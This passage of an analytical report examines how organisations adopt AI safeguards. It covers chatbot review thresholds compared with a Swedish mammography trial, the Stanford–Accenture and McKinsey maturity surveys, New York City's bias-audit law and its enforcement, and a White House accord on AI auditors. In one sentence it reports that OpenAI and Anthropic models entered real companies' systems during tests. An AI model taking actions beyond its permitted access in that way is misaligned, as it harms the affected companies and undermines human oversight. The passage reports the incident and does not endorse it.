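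The trial also combined two changes, using the program both to set how many radiologists read an image and to show them where to look. Removing a reader alone is unlikely to have raised detection, so the marks and visible scores probably account for much of the improvement. A company that copied only the routing might save as much work without catching more errors.

A person also read every image in the trial, whereas the lender plans to let its chatbot answer 90% of customers with no review. Another trial in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* is closer to the lender's plan. It compared AI alone with two radiologists on the same women, and the AI found 98% as many cancers as the radiologists did. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, distinguishes flagging something in an image from open-ended reasoning, and finds the strongest evidence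 of benefit in two image tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy. Answering customers' questions is closer to open-ended reasoning.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Passing a case to a person helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the model. If the lender's staff correct only half of the errors in the conversations they review, the savings fall to £30,000, the same as the cost of the review. Reviewers may find it hard to disagree, because even in the tenth of conversations with the lowest confidence, 88% of the chatbot's answers are right, and a reviewer who approves everything will rarely be wrong.

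As a sensible precaution, the Swedish researchers told radiologists to read each image first and turn on the program's marks only at the end. But the precaution was incomplete because the radiologists could see the risk score throughout. They also had instructions to call back any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

False alarms barely rose, which suggests that the radiologists did not simply accept every flag. Deference to low scores is harder to detect. A radiologist who sees a score of 1, and knows that nobody else will read the image, may look less carefully. The interval cancer rate did not rise overall, so any effect was probably small. But 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening images, and less experienced reviewers might rely on the program more.

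The lender can measure this in its own team by adding conversations with known errors to the queue and counting how many the staff correct. For some of the other conversations, it can ask staff to write their own answer before they see the chatbot's. If staff correct fewer than half of the planted errors, the review is probably losing money.

Showing customers the confidence score is a poor substitute for review. Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings and that withholding the answer is often better.

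### Errors made with confidence

A threshold catches only the errors that come with low scores. In the agreement test, between 9% and 20% of all questions still got a wrong answer after the check. The lender expects 800 errors a year among the conversations its staff never see. Raising the threshold would catch some of these but do little about systematic mistakes. If one of the lender's documents gives an outdated interest rate, the chatbot may repeat it every time, with high confidence and perfect agreement between its answers.

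In Sweden, at least one radiologist read every image, and the researchers could learn of missed cancers from later diagnoses. The lender has no equivalent checks. A customer who receives a wrong answer may never find out, or may leave without complaining.

The random check used to estimate the lender's overall error rate also works for the conversations that the chatbot handles alone. If the lender's estimates are right, about 0.9% of these contain an error, so a sample of 300 should include about three with errors and would cost £900 to read. Finding ten would strongly suggest that the score no longer works or that something in the lender's documents has changed.

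## Surveys of adoption: the Stanford and Accenture study of 1,000 companies

Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta publish more about their safeguards than most companies do, so they are a poor guide to what other companies have in place. The most direct way to learn what those companies do is to survey them. Researchers can also search for audits that companies must post by law, or read government records of individual systems, but neither source covers much of the private sector.

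Reuel and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of this kind in February and March 2024. They asked executives at 1,000 companies which AI risks they faced and how far they had adopted measures against them. The final version of their paper appeared in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its main results match those of their 2024 preprint. The final version adds the definition of responsible AI that respondents saw, a reason for giving every measure equal weight, and an acknowledgement of Accenture's financial support. It leaves out the preprint's charts of maturity by region.

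### Who answered

The companies had annual revenue of at least $500 million and came from 19 industries and about 20 countries. A senior person answered for each company, usually a chief executive or another top officer, though board members and directors of AI engineering could also take part. The questionnaire had 39 questions and took up to half an hour.

A recruitment firm found respondents through LinkedIn and partner organisations, and rewarded them for taking part. The firm collected more than 15,897 responses, of which about 1,000 were kept in the final sample, according to *Responsible AI*, a chapter of Stanford's yearly AI Index (Reuel, 2024). The researchers dropped companies that were too small, people who knew nothing about their company's decisions on responsible AI, and answers that looked careless, such as those completed unusually quickly.

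The questionnaire also ended early for respondents who named no AI risk and expected no AI regulation or liability within five years. Their companies probably have the fewest safeguards, so leaving them out raises the adoption rates. The results describe large companies that already consider AI risk to some extent.

### From answers to a score

Respondents first chose the risks relevant to their company from a list of 13. The most common choice was privacy and data governance (51%), followed by security (47%), reliability (45%) and transparency (44%). Only 29% chose fairness. The other eight risks were human interaction (such as misuse or overreliance), society, the environment, customers, reputation, accountability, legal compliance and business risks such as a poor return on investment.

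Respondents then rated measures against the risks they had chosen. Each measure had five possible answers:

1. **Not applied.**
2. **Assessing:** the company is considering the measure but has not used it.
3. **Ad hoc:** the company has used it on some systems, case by case.
4. **Rolling out:** the company has defined its requirements and is introducing the measure for all relevant systems.
5. **Fully operationalised:** the company requires the measure for all its relevant AI systems.

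The six reliability measures were:

- handling model errors and low-confidence outputs
- backup plans to keep the system available
- red teaming, described as evaluation for vulnerabilities or harmful behaviour
- preventing adversarial attacks
- confidence scoring for outputs
- test cases that cover a wide range of situations

The five fairness measures were:

- collecting data that represents the expected users
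- opening methods and data sources to outside scrutiny
- involving a diverse range of people in development or review
- comparing performance across demographic groups
- using technical bias mitigation during development

Reuel and colleagues turned the answers into a score for operational maturity, meaning how completely a company has adopted system-level measures. A fully operationalised measure earns 100 points and any other answer earns 0. The score is the average over all the measures for the risks that the company named:

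operational score = 100 × fully operationalised measures ÷ all measures for the named risks

Suppose a company names reliability and fairness as its only risks. It has fully operationalised three of the six reliability measures and one of the five fairness measures, so it scores 100 × 4/11, or about 36, which is level 2 of the study's five-level maturity model. If it had named only reliability, it would have scored 100 × 3/6, or 50, and reached level 3. Its systems would be no safer, and it would have paid less attention to how they treat different groups.

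Under this rule, a measure also adds nothing to the score until it is fully adopted. If the company were rolling out the other seven measures, it would still score 36, the same as if it had never considered them. A company that was rolling out all 11 but had finished none would score 0 and be placed at level 1, defined in the model as not mitigating identified risks on a system level.

### Policies ahead of practice?

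Reuel and colleagues scored organisational maturity separately, using questions about matters such as leadership, staff training, risk management and monitoring. The two sets of results look very different:

| Level | Score | Companies at this level, operational | Companies at this level, organisational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0–12.5 | 9.3% | 0% |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | 43.3% | 2.7% |
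| 3. Determined | 37.5–62.5 | 40.6% | 25.0% |
| 4. Managed | 62.5–87.5 | 6.0% | 63.4% |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5–100 | 0.8% | 8.9% |

The average operational score was about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. Only eight of the 1,000 companies reached the top operational level, and none reached the top level on both scales. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies have built formal structures for responsible AI faster than they have applied measures to their systems, and warn that such companies may look better prepared than they are.

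The organisational and operational scales award points differently. The five answers to an organisational question earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, so a company gets credit for partial progress, whereas only the top answer on a system-level measure earns any points. The paper's regressions imply an average organisational score of about 70, and some of its lead over the operational score must come from this difference in scoring.

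Reuel and colleagues published the full spread of answers for six measures on human interaction, such as filters and user training, and six on data quality. For each of these 12 measures, between 74% and 85% of the companies that rated it had fully operationalised it or were rolling it out. As a rough check, if these answers were scored with the points used on the organisational scale, both groups of measures would average between 75 and 80, above the organisational average.

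On risk identification, an organisational question, companies average 65 points with partial credit. Under the strict rule, which counts only a fully operationalised process, the average would be 48. This is still higher than 35, so some of the gap may be real, but its size depends heavily on the scoring.

A good argument for the strict rule is that a company still rolling out a defence has systems without it, and an attacker needs only one. But then the organisational questions should follow the same rule before anyone compares the two.

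### Adoption of the four safeguards

The paper's charts give adoption rates for three of the four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Closest item in the questionnaire | Fully operationalised, among companies that named the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Evaluation for vulnerabilities or harmful behaviour | 34.1% |
| Adversarial defences | Measures to prevent adversarial attacks | 34.1% |
| Uncertainty quantification | Confidence scoring for outputs | 32.0% |
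| Uncertainty quantification | Handling model errors and low-confidence outputs | 25.9% |
| Bias mitigation | Technical bias mitigation during development | No figure published |

Only the companies that named reliability as a risk, about 450 of the 1,000, answered the questions in the first four rows, so the 34% for red teaming represents roughly 150 companies. The survey has no information about red teaming at the other 550, some of which may well do it, for example because they worry about security.

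Companies that named security as a risk rated a separate item that combined adversarial testing, vulnerability assessments and data protection, and 31.6% had fully operationalised it. Because the item combines these activities, the figure is not a second estimate of adoption for any one of them.

If the companies were a random sample, each reliability figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The difference between red teaming and confidence scoring is therefore too small to matter. The lower figure for handling low-confidence outputs is more interesting, because a confidence score protects people only if the company acts on it.

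Reuel reported in 2024 that companies had fully operationalised an average of 1.97 of the five fairness measures, or 39%, but gave no separate rate for technical bias mitigation. That rate could be well above or below 39%, since collecting representative data and changing how a model is trained are very different tasks. Reuel also reported averages of 2.16 of the six reliability measures and 1.94 of the five security measures.

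These averages do not quite match the charts published a year later. The adoption rates of all the measures on a list should add up to the average number adopted, but in the 2025 charts they add up to 1.89 for reliability and 1.87 for security. The 2024 figures for security also conflict with one another. The global average should fall between the lowest and highest regional averages, but Reuel put it at 1.94, while the averages for the five regions that make up the total run from 2.24 to 2.46.

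Other results have similar problems. The 2025 paper gives the share of companies with a dedicated executive for responsible AI as 25% in the text but 42% in an appendix chart. These problems do not change the broad finding that most companies had fully adopted only a minority of the measures, but they are a good reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

### More risks, lower scores

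Companies that named more risks had slightly lower operational scores, by 0.65 points on average for each additional risk. The association is unlikely to be pure chance (*p* = 0.034), but the number of risks accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in scores.

Reuel and colleagues suggest that many risks are complicated and expensive to manage at once. That is plausible, but the survey measured everything at the same moment and cannot show that naming risks lowers maturity. Several other explanations fit equally well:

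- **Scoring.** Naming another risk usually adds measures to the average. If companies deal with their most serious risks first, the added measures will be the ones they have neglected.
- **Candour.** A respondent who thinks hard about what could go wrong may also be more willing to admit that a measure is incomplete.
- **Reverse causation.** A company with weak safeguards has more to worry about, while one that has dealt with a risk may no longer consider it relevant.
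- **Type of business.** A bank that uses AI to make lending decisions faces more risks than a manufacturer that uses it to schedule deliveries, and may also find them harder to control.

Among real companies that were alike in the other risks they named, those that also named fairness scored 2.9 points higher, whereas the invented company above lost 14 points by naming it. Perhaps a company that recognises unfair treatment as a risk is more careful in general.

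The paper also reports that companies more exposed to regulation score lower on both scales, but the researchers appear to have read this result backwards. The questionnaire lists the answers on regulation as already regulated, regulated within three years, within five years, not expecting regulation, and unsure. If the researchers numbered these answers 1 to 5, a higher number mostly means less regulation, so a negative coefficient means that companies expecting less regulation score lower.

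The paper does not state the numbering, but it can be inferred from the average scores. With this order, the regressions on regulation imply averages of about 37 for operational maturity and 70 for organisational maturity, the same as the regressions on the number of risks. The opposite order would give about 33 and 67. A company already subject to AI rules therefore scored about seven points higher on operational maturity than one that expected none. This removes the paper's evidence that regulation goes with weaker safeguards, but it does not prove that regulation works, since regulated industries such as banking had risk departments long before they had AI.

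### Who should reduce the risk?

Of the respondents, 88% agreed or strongly agreed that the developers of foundation models, rather than the organisations that use them, will be responsible for mitigating all the associated risks. Foundation models are large general models on which other companies build.

This belief is dangerous for a deployer. Some attacks still worked after Google DeepMind trained Gemini to resist hidden instructions, and much of the remaining protection depends on what the deployer lets the model read and do. A developer cannot decide, for example, whether the lender's chatbot may open another customer's records.

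The 88% may exaggerate how firmly companies hold this view. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one gave no option for developers and deployers to share the work. In the same set of questions, 72% agreed that employees and end users will play a pivotal role in identifying and mitigating risks, so at least 60% agreed with both statements. Some may have meant that the developer should be legally liable while their own staff watch for risks.

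Reuel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about responsibility makes companies hesitate to adopt measures, which would help explain the low operational scores. They do not test this by comparing the scores of companies that agreed with the statement with the scores of those that did not, although the survey contains the data to do so.

### What companies reported in 2025

The consulting firm McKinsey has since run two surveys with Stanford's AI Index. For the second, described in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), it questioned about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the relevant chapter of this year's AI Index, compares the risks they considered relevant with those they were actively mitigating:

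| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 44% | 29% | 15 points |
| Fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

At least a third of the organisations that saw unintended autonomous actions as a relevant risk were doing nothing about them, and at least a quarter of those concerned about fairness were not acting on it. The survey closed about six months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so the figures for autonomous actions may have changed since. McKinsey found especially wide gaps between concern and action for personal privacy and intellectual property infringement.

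The 71% for inaccuracy is not comparable with the 26% to 35% of companies that had fully operationalised each reliability measure in 2024, because the two surveys used different questions. A company whose staff occasionally check a chatbot's answers can say that it is mitigating inaccuracy, but it could not have said in the earlier survey that it required a reliability measure for all relevant systems. The later questions also concern risks rather than methods, so they give no adoption rate for red teaming or the other three safeguards.

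McKinsey's maturity scores cannot be used to measure progress since the earlier survey either, although the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-level scale. At level 1, a company has developed basic practices; at level 2, it is integrating them; at level 3, it has all the necessary practices in place; and at level 4, it has a comprehensive and proactive programme fully in operation.

The average company in the 2024 study was at about level 2.5 of 5 for operational maturity and 3.8 of 5 for organisational maturity. McKinsey's 2.3 can't be meaningfully compared with either score, because the questions, the companies and the definitions of the levels all differ. Level 1 in the earlier study, for example, describes a company with no measures, while McKinsey's level 1 describes one that has already made a start. Converting the scores to shares of the top level doesn't remove these differences,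 and McKinsey's 58% would appear as an improvement on the operational score (49%) but a decline from the organisational score (76%).

The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is better evidence of progress because both figures come from the same series. However, McKinsey added the control of AI agents to the second survey as a fifth area, alongside the existing four (strategy, risk management, data and technology, and governance). Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher on agents, so the addition may have held the average down. Neither survey includes organisations from China, whereas the 2024 study recruited there.

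The findings on incidents are less secure because they rest on few organisations. About 8% reported an AI incident in each survey, and 8% of 500 is only about 40. Among those reporting an incident, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that called their own response excellent fell from 28% to 18%. If four of the 40 had answered differently, these figures would have moved by ten points.

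### How much the scale decides

Other surveys of large companies give almost any answer a reader might want:

- In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2025), 61% of 310 US business leaders placed their company at one of the two stages where responsible AI is part of core operations and decisions.
- BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* describes an earlier study by the consulting firm BCG, which put 21% of organisations at the highest of four stages.
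- Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, from a company that sells technology services, finds that just 2% meet its standards for best practice.
- In the 2024 study by Reuel and colleagues, 9% reached the top level for organisational maturity and 0.8% for operational maturity.

Some of this range reflects different years, countries and companies, but most of it probably comes from where each survey sets its thresholds. Companies generally look better the more a survey lets respondents place their own company on a scale. The lowest results come from adding up answers about particular practices.

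The BCG study supports this explanation. According to *There are four distinct stages of RAI maturity*, 35% of organisations believed they had fully implemented a responsible AI programme, but BCG placed only 21% at its top stage after asking about seven areas, including fairness and data privacy. One author expressed surprise at how many organisations were too optimistic. After a more recent survey with MIT Sloan Management Review, BCG complained that many companies were "chasing the label, not the substance".

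### Can an executive know the answer?

Even detailed questions depend on what the respondent knows. An executive can choose "fully operationalised" accurately only if they know of every relevant AI system in the company. Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) describes a survey by the accounting firm EY in which two-thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy their own AI agents in some form. Only 60% of those companies had formal, organisation-wide policies for this, and half said they did not have high visibility into how employees used agents. An executive at such a company may sincerely report that every AI system goes through red teaming while being unaware of some of the systems in use.

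The survey's wording is also a problem because it counts a measure as fully operationalised if the company requires it, whether or not anyone carries it out. For example, a lender that still required staff review after cutting the review team would receive the 100 points for that measure.

The survey questions also don't measure the quality of the safeguards. Some of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed described pressure to go easy on the defenders or to stop, but their executives could still have reported that the organisation did red teaming. Likewise, a defence against hidden instructions would earn full points even if it failed against adaptive attacks.

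Most of these problems raise the reported adoption rates, as does respondents' wish to make their companies look responsible. The strict scoring lowers them, because a measure that protects nine systems out of ten gets no credit. The survey provides no way to separate these effects in the final figure.

### Sponsors with something to sell

Accenture helped to fund the 2024 study and collect its data, and employs four of the seven authors. It also sells advice on responsible AI and help with putting it into practice, so it could benefit from a finding that most companies have good intentions but poor execution. McKinsey, BCG, PwC, EY and Infosys sell related services too.

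The figures may still be accurate. Reuel and colleagues published their full questionnaire and scoring rules, and without them nobody could have spotted the effect of partial credit or the apparent mistake about regulation. The commercial interest is easier to see in how results are interpreted. McKinsey reports that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI have higher maturity and are far more likely to gain materially from AI, and concludes that such spending is "a key enabler" of value. But a company that can spend that much on responsible AI is probably large and rich, and has probably spent much more on AI itself, either of which could explain the gains.

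McKinsey's comparison of accountability has the same weakness. Organisations that had given someone clear responsibility for the work averaged 2.6, and those without averaged 1.8. Appointing someone may well help, but a company that takes AI risk seriously is likely to make the appointment and do the other work too.

### What surveys can still do

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of self-reporting. They say that people tend to answer surveys too positively, that the companies willing to take part may differ from the rest, and that readers should be cautious about generalising the results. To reduce these problems, they kept answers anonymous, tested the questionnaire in advance, asked some questions indirectly and reversed the direction of others to catch people who ticked the same box throughout. They considered interviews but chose a questionnaire to reach more companies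 in more countries.

The researchers also defend using a simple average. Some measures matter more than others, but which ones depends on the system, so the researchers saw no objective way to weight them across 19 industries. This is fair, since red teaming matters more for a chatbot connected to customer records than for a program that forecasts demand for paper towels. For the same reason, two companies with the same score may face very different residual risks.

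Even so, surveys can collect information that no public document contains. Few companies publish whether they score their models' confidence, and fewer would publicly admit that they do not, but they can say so anonymously without consequences. Low figures are also more believable than high ones, because respondents have little reason to hide a safeguard they have. If only a third of large companies that worry about reliability report requiring red teaming for all relevant systems, the share that carries it out on all of them is probably no higher.

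Surveys can also show why companies hold back. A public record might reveal that a company has no fairness test, but not that nobody there knows how to run one. In McKinsey's second survey, 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle to responsible AI, 48% named budgets and 41% named uncertainty about regulation.

Researchers could make the answers more reliable by asking for facts that a respondent has to look up, such as the date of the last red-team exercise on a named system, how many of its findings remain open, or the success rate of attacks adapted to the current defence. Fewer executives would be able to answer, and the share unable to do so would also be worth publishing.

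## New York City's bias audit law and the search for posted audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to post bias audits of certain hiring tools on their websites. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers could therefore look for evidence of bias testing instead of relying on surveys, which depend on what executives know and are willing to admit, but they had trouble interpreting what they found.

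### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to an "automated employment decision tool". This is software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law covers screening at any stage as well as the final choice. It applies to jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, and to fully remote jobs associated with an office there.

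The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and answers common questions about it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law does not cover software that only finds people and invites them to apply, because those people are not yet candidates, so it does not cover a job ad that Meta shows mostly to men.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. Most employers rent their tools. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens.

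The employer must then post a summary on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. The department's rules, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), require the employer to keep the summary up for at least six months after last using the tool. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

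A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500 each. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which assumes one violation a day at the top rate. Each failure to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, so an employer that notified nobody might owe much more.

### The impact ratio

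The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from the group with the highest selection rate, the first group's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. US employers and regulators often use 0.8 as a rough threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. The first group would need a selection rate of 40% to reach it. A ratio below 0.8 can lead to scrutiny but does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may have a legitimate reason for the difference. Discrimination is also possible when the ratio is above 0.8.

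Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. This invented example shows why the combination matters:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |

The tool selects women, men, Black applicants and white applicants at the same 40% rate, so the separate ratios for sex and race are all 1.0. Meta's measure of ad delivery would miss the same kind of disparity.

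The ratio is also imprecise, especially in small samples. With 100 applicants in each group, a measured ratio of 0.6 is consistent with a true ratio from about 0.42 to 0.86, so the true ratio could be on either side of the threshold. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to about 0.54 to 0.67. The department sets no standard for statistical significance, but it lets auditors exclude a group from the calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

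Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a disparity in whom an employer hires. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 48% of one and 52% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that includes 5% of the first group and 15% of the second, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.33.

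Auditors normally use records of real applicants, which can come from several employers that use the same tool. Unlike Meta, which guesses people's race, auditors are not allowed to guess anyone's race or sex, so the ratios exclude applicants who decline to state theirs. The summary must include the number of applicants excluded for this reason.

The law requires employers to measure and publish these ratios, but not to improve them. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool unchanged, as long as it complies with other laws against discrimination. A posted audit is therefore evidence of bias testing but not of bias mitigation. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

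### Searching 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. They searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, but did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed, and found two more audits this way.

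| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

Even the 5% may be too high for employers in general. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The list also included employers added from an earlier search, which had found 14 with audits. If all 14 were on the list, a random draw would include about 11 of them, so more than half of the 18 audits might come from employers the researchers already knew had one. Some of the 14 may have qualified for the list anyway, which would make the overestimate smaller.

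The documents were hard to find and to understand. Employers put them in footers, FAQs and downloadable files. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and only 31% of the records they thought might be audits were audits. None of the audits explained the results well enough for an applicant to act on them. Applicants also had nothing to compare the results with, because employers don't have to publish the same ratios for human recruiters.

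### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The other 373 employers may all have complied with the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. Their legal consequences differ under the city's rules:

| Explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if the decision is wrong |
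| It uses a covered tool but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, since the rules require clear and conspicuous posting |

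An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "substantially assist or replace". Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives its score 40% of the weight, and interviews and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 50% each. It needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule the interview, even though it gives the score more weight than the first employer does.

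Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants rarely know how an employer weighs its criteria. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Stopping removes the algorithm's bias from those decisions, but the recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased.

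Anyone can check the audits that the search found, but they can't show the rate of adoption because nobody knows how many employers should have posted one. The Stanford and Accenture survey, by contrast, covered a known number of companies but relied on what they reported about themselves.

### Which audits reach the public

The posted results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Either nearly all these tools treat groups similarly, or employers with bad results tend not to post them.

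Wright and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but removed it before the students began their search. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have stopped using the tool. The interviews are second-hand evidence, but they fit the employers' incentives. Posting a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines.

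The posted audits also leave out some of the people most at risk of unequal treatment. They omit about 20% of impact ratios because the groups were below the 2% limit, and most of the missing ratios are for Indigenous groups.

Wright and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could set a minimum ratio, define covered tools by what they do instead of how an employer uses them, and collect all the audits in one place. A legal benefit for employers that test could also help. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 moves in that direction. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, and it requires employers to give notice but not to commission audits.

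### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits. The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints by telephone and repeated one of the department's compliance checks.

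The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two about automated hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). Some complaints may not have reached it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's 311 helpline misdirected 75% of test calls and told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if nobody tells them that software screened them out.

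The department examined 32 companies with posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These 17 are potential violations, not legal findings, and one of the 32 companies may account for several. The companies came from lists of employers with posted audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check shows that a posted audit can be defective, but it does not estimate how many employers failed to post a required one.

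The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Its commissioner at the time had told the City Council in June that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The lack of expertise and resources explains the weak enforcement, but the lack of evidence of non-compliance is not reassuring, because the department received so few complaints and rarely looked for violations itself.

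The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

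### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), an account of an October council hearing, describes Levine's strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws.

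The rules on bias audits appear not to have changed. The Washington Legal Foundation reported no amendment in August, when the department's web page on the law still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and Hoodline reported a proposal in May for a city AI watchdog. More staff could help the department find defective audits. Outsiders still can't draw conclusions from a missing audit, because employers decide whether their tools fall under the law.

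### Outside auditors for AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that includes outside audits much broader than New York City's bias audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

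The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

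| | New York City's law | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Any employer using a covered tool | Six named companies |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | "Model safety"; detailed remit unclear |
| Who counts as independent | Defined in the city's rules | Unclear |
| What the public will see | Summary with impact ratios | A plan for safety controls; release of audit findings unclear |
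| Penalty | Up to $1,500 per violation | None |

The auditors' remit could mean testing the models directly, checking whether each company ran its own tests, or only confirming that it has a written procedure. According to the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN (2026), the companies are due to publish a roadmap of technical safety controls by the end of the year, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. An audit report could show whether the companies had carried out the plans in the roadmap.

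Another problem is that the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors should check against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but New York's experience supports the concern. The Comptroller found possible problems with auditors' independence even though the city had defined independence.

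The accord does avoid the problem of the missing denominator, because the six companies that promised to hire an auditor are publicly known. If only four have named one by January, the public can ask the other two why. To learn whether the audits make the models any safer, outsiders would also need to know what each auditor tested, which problems it found and whether the company fixed them.

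## US federal agencies' records of AI uses and safeguards

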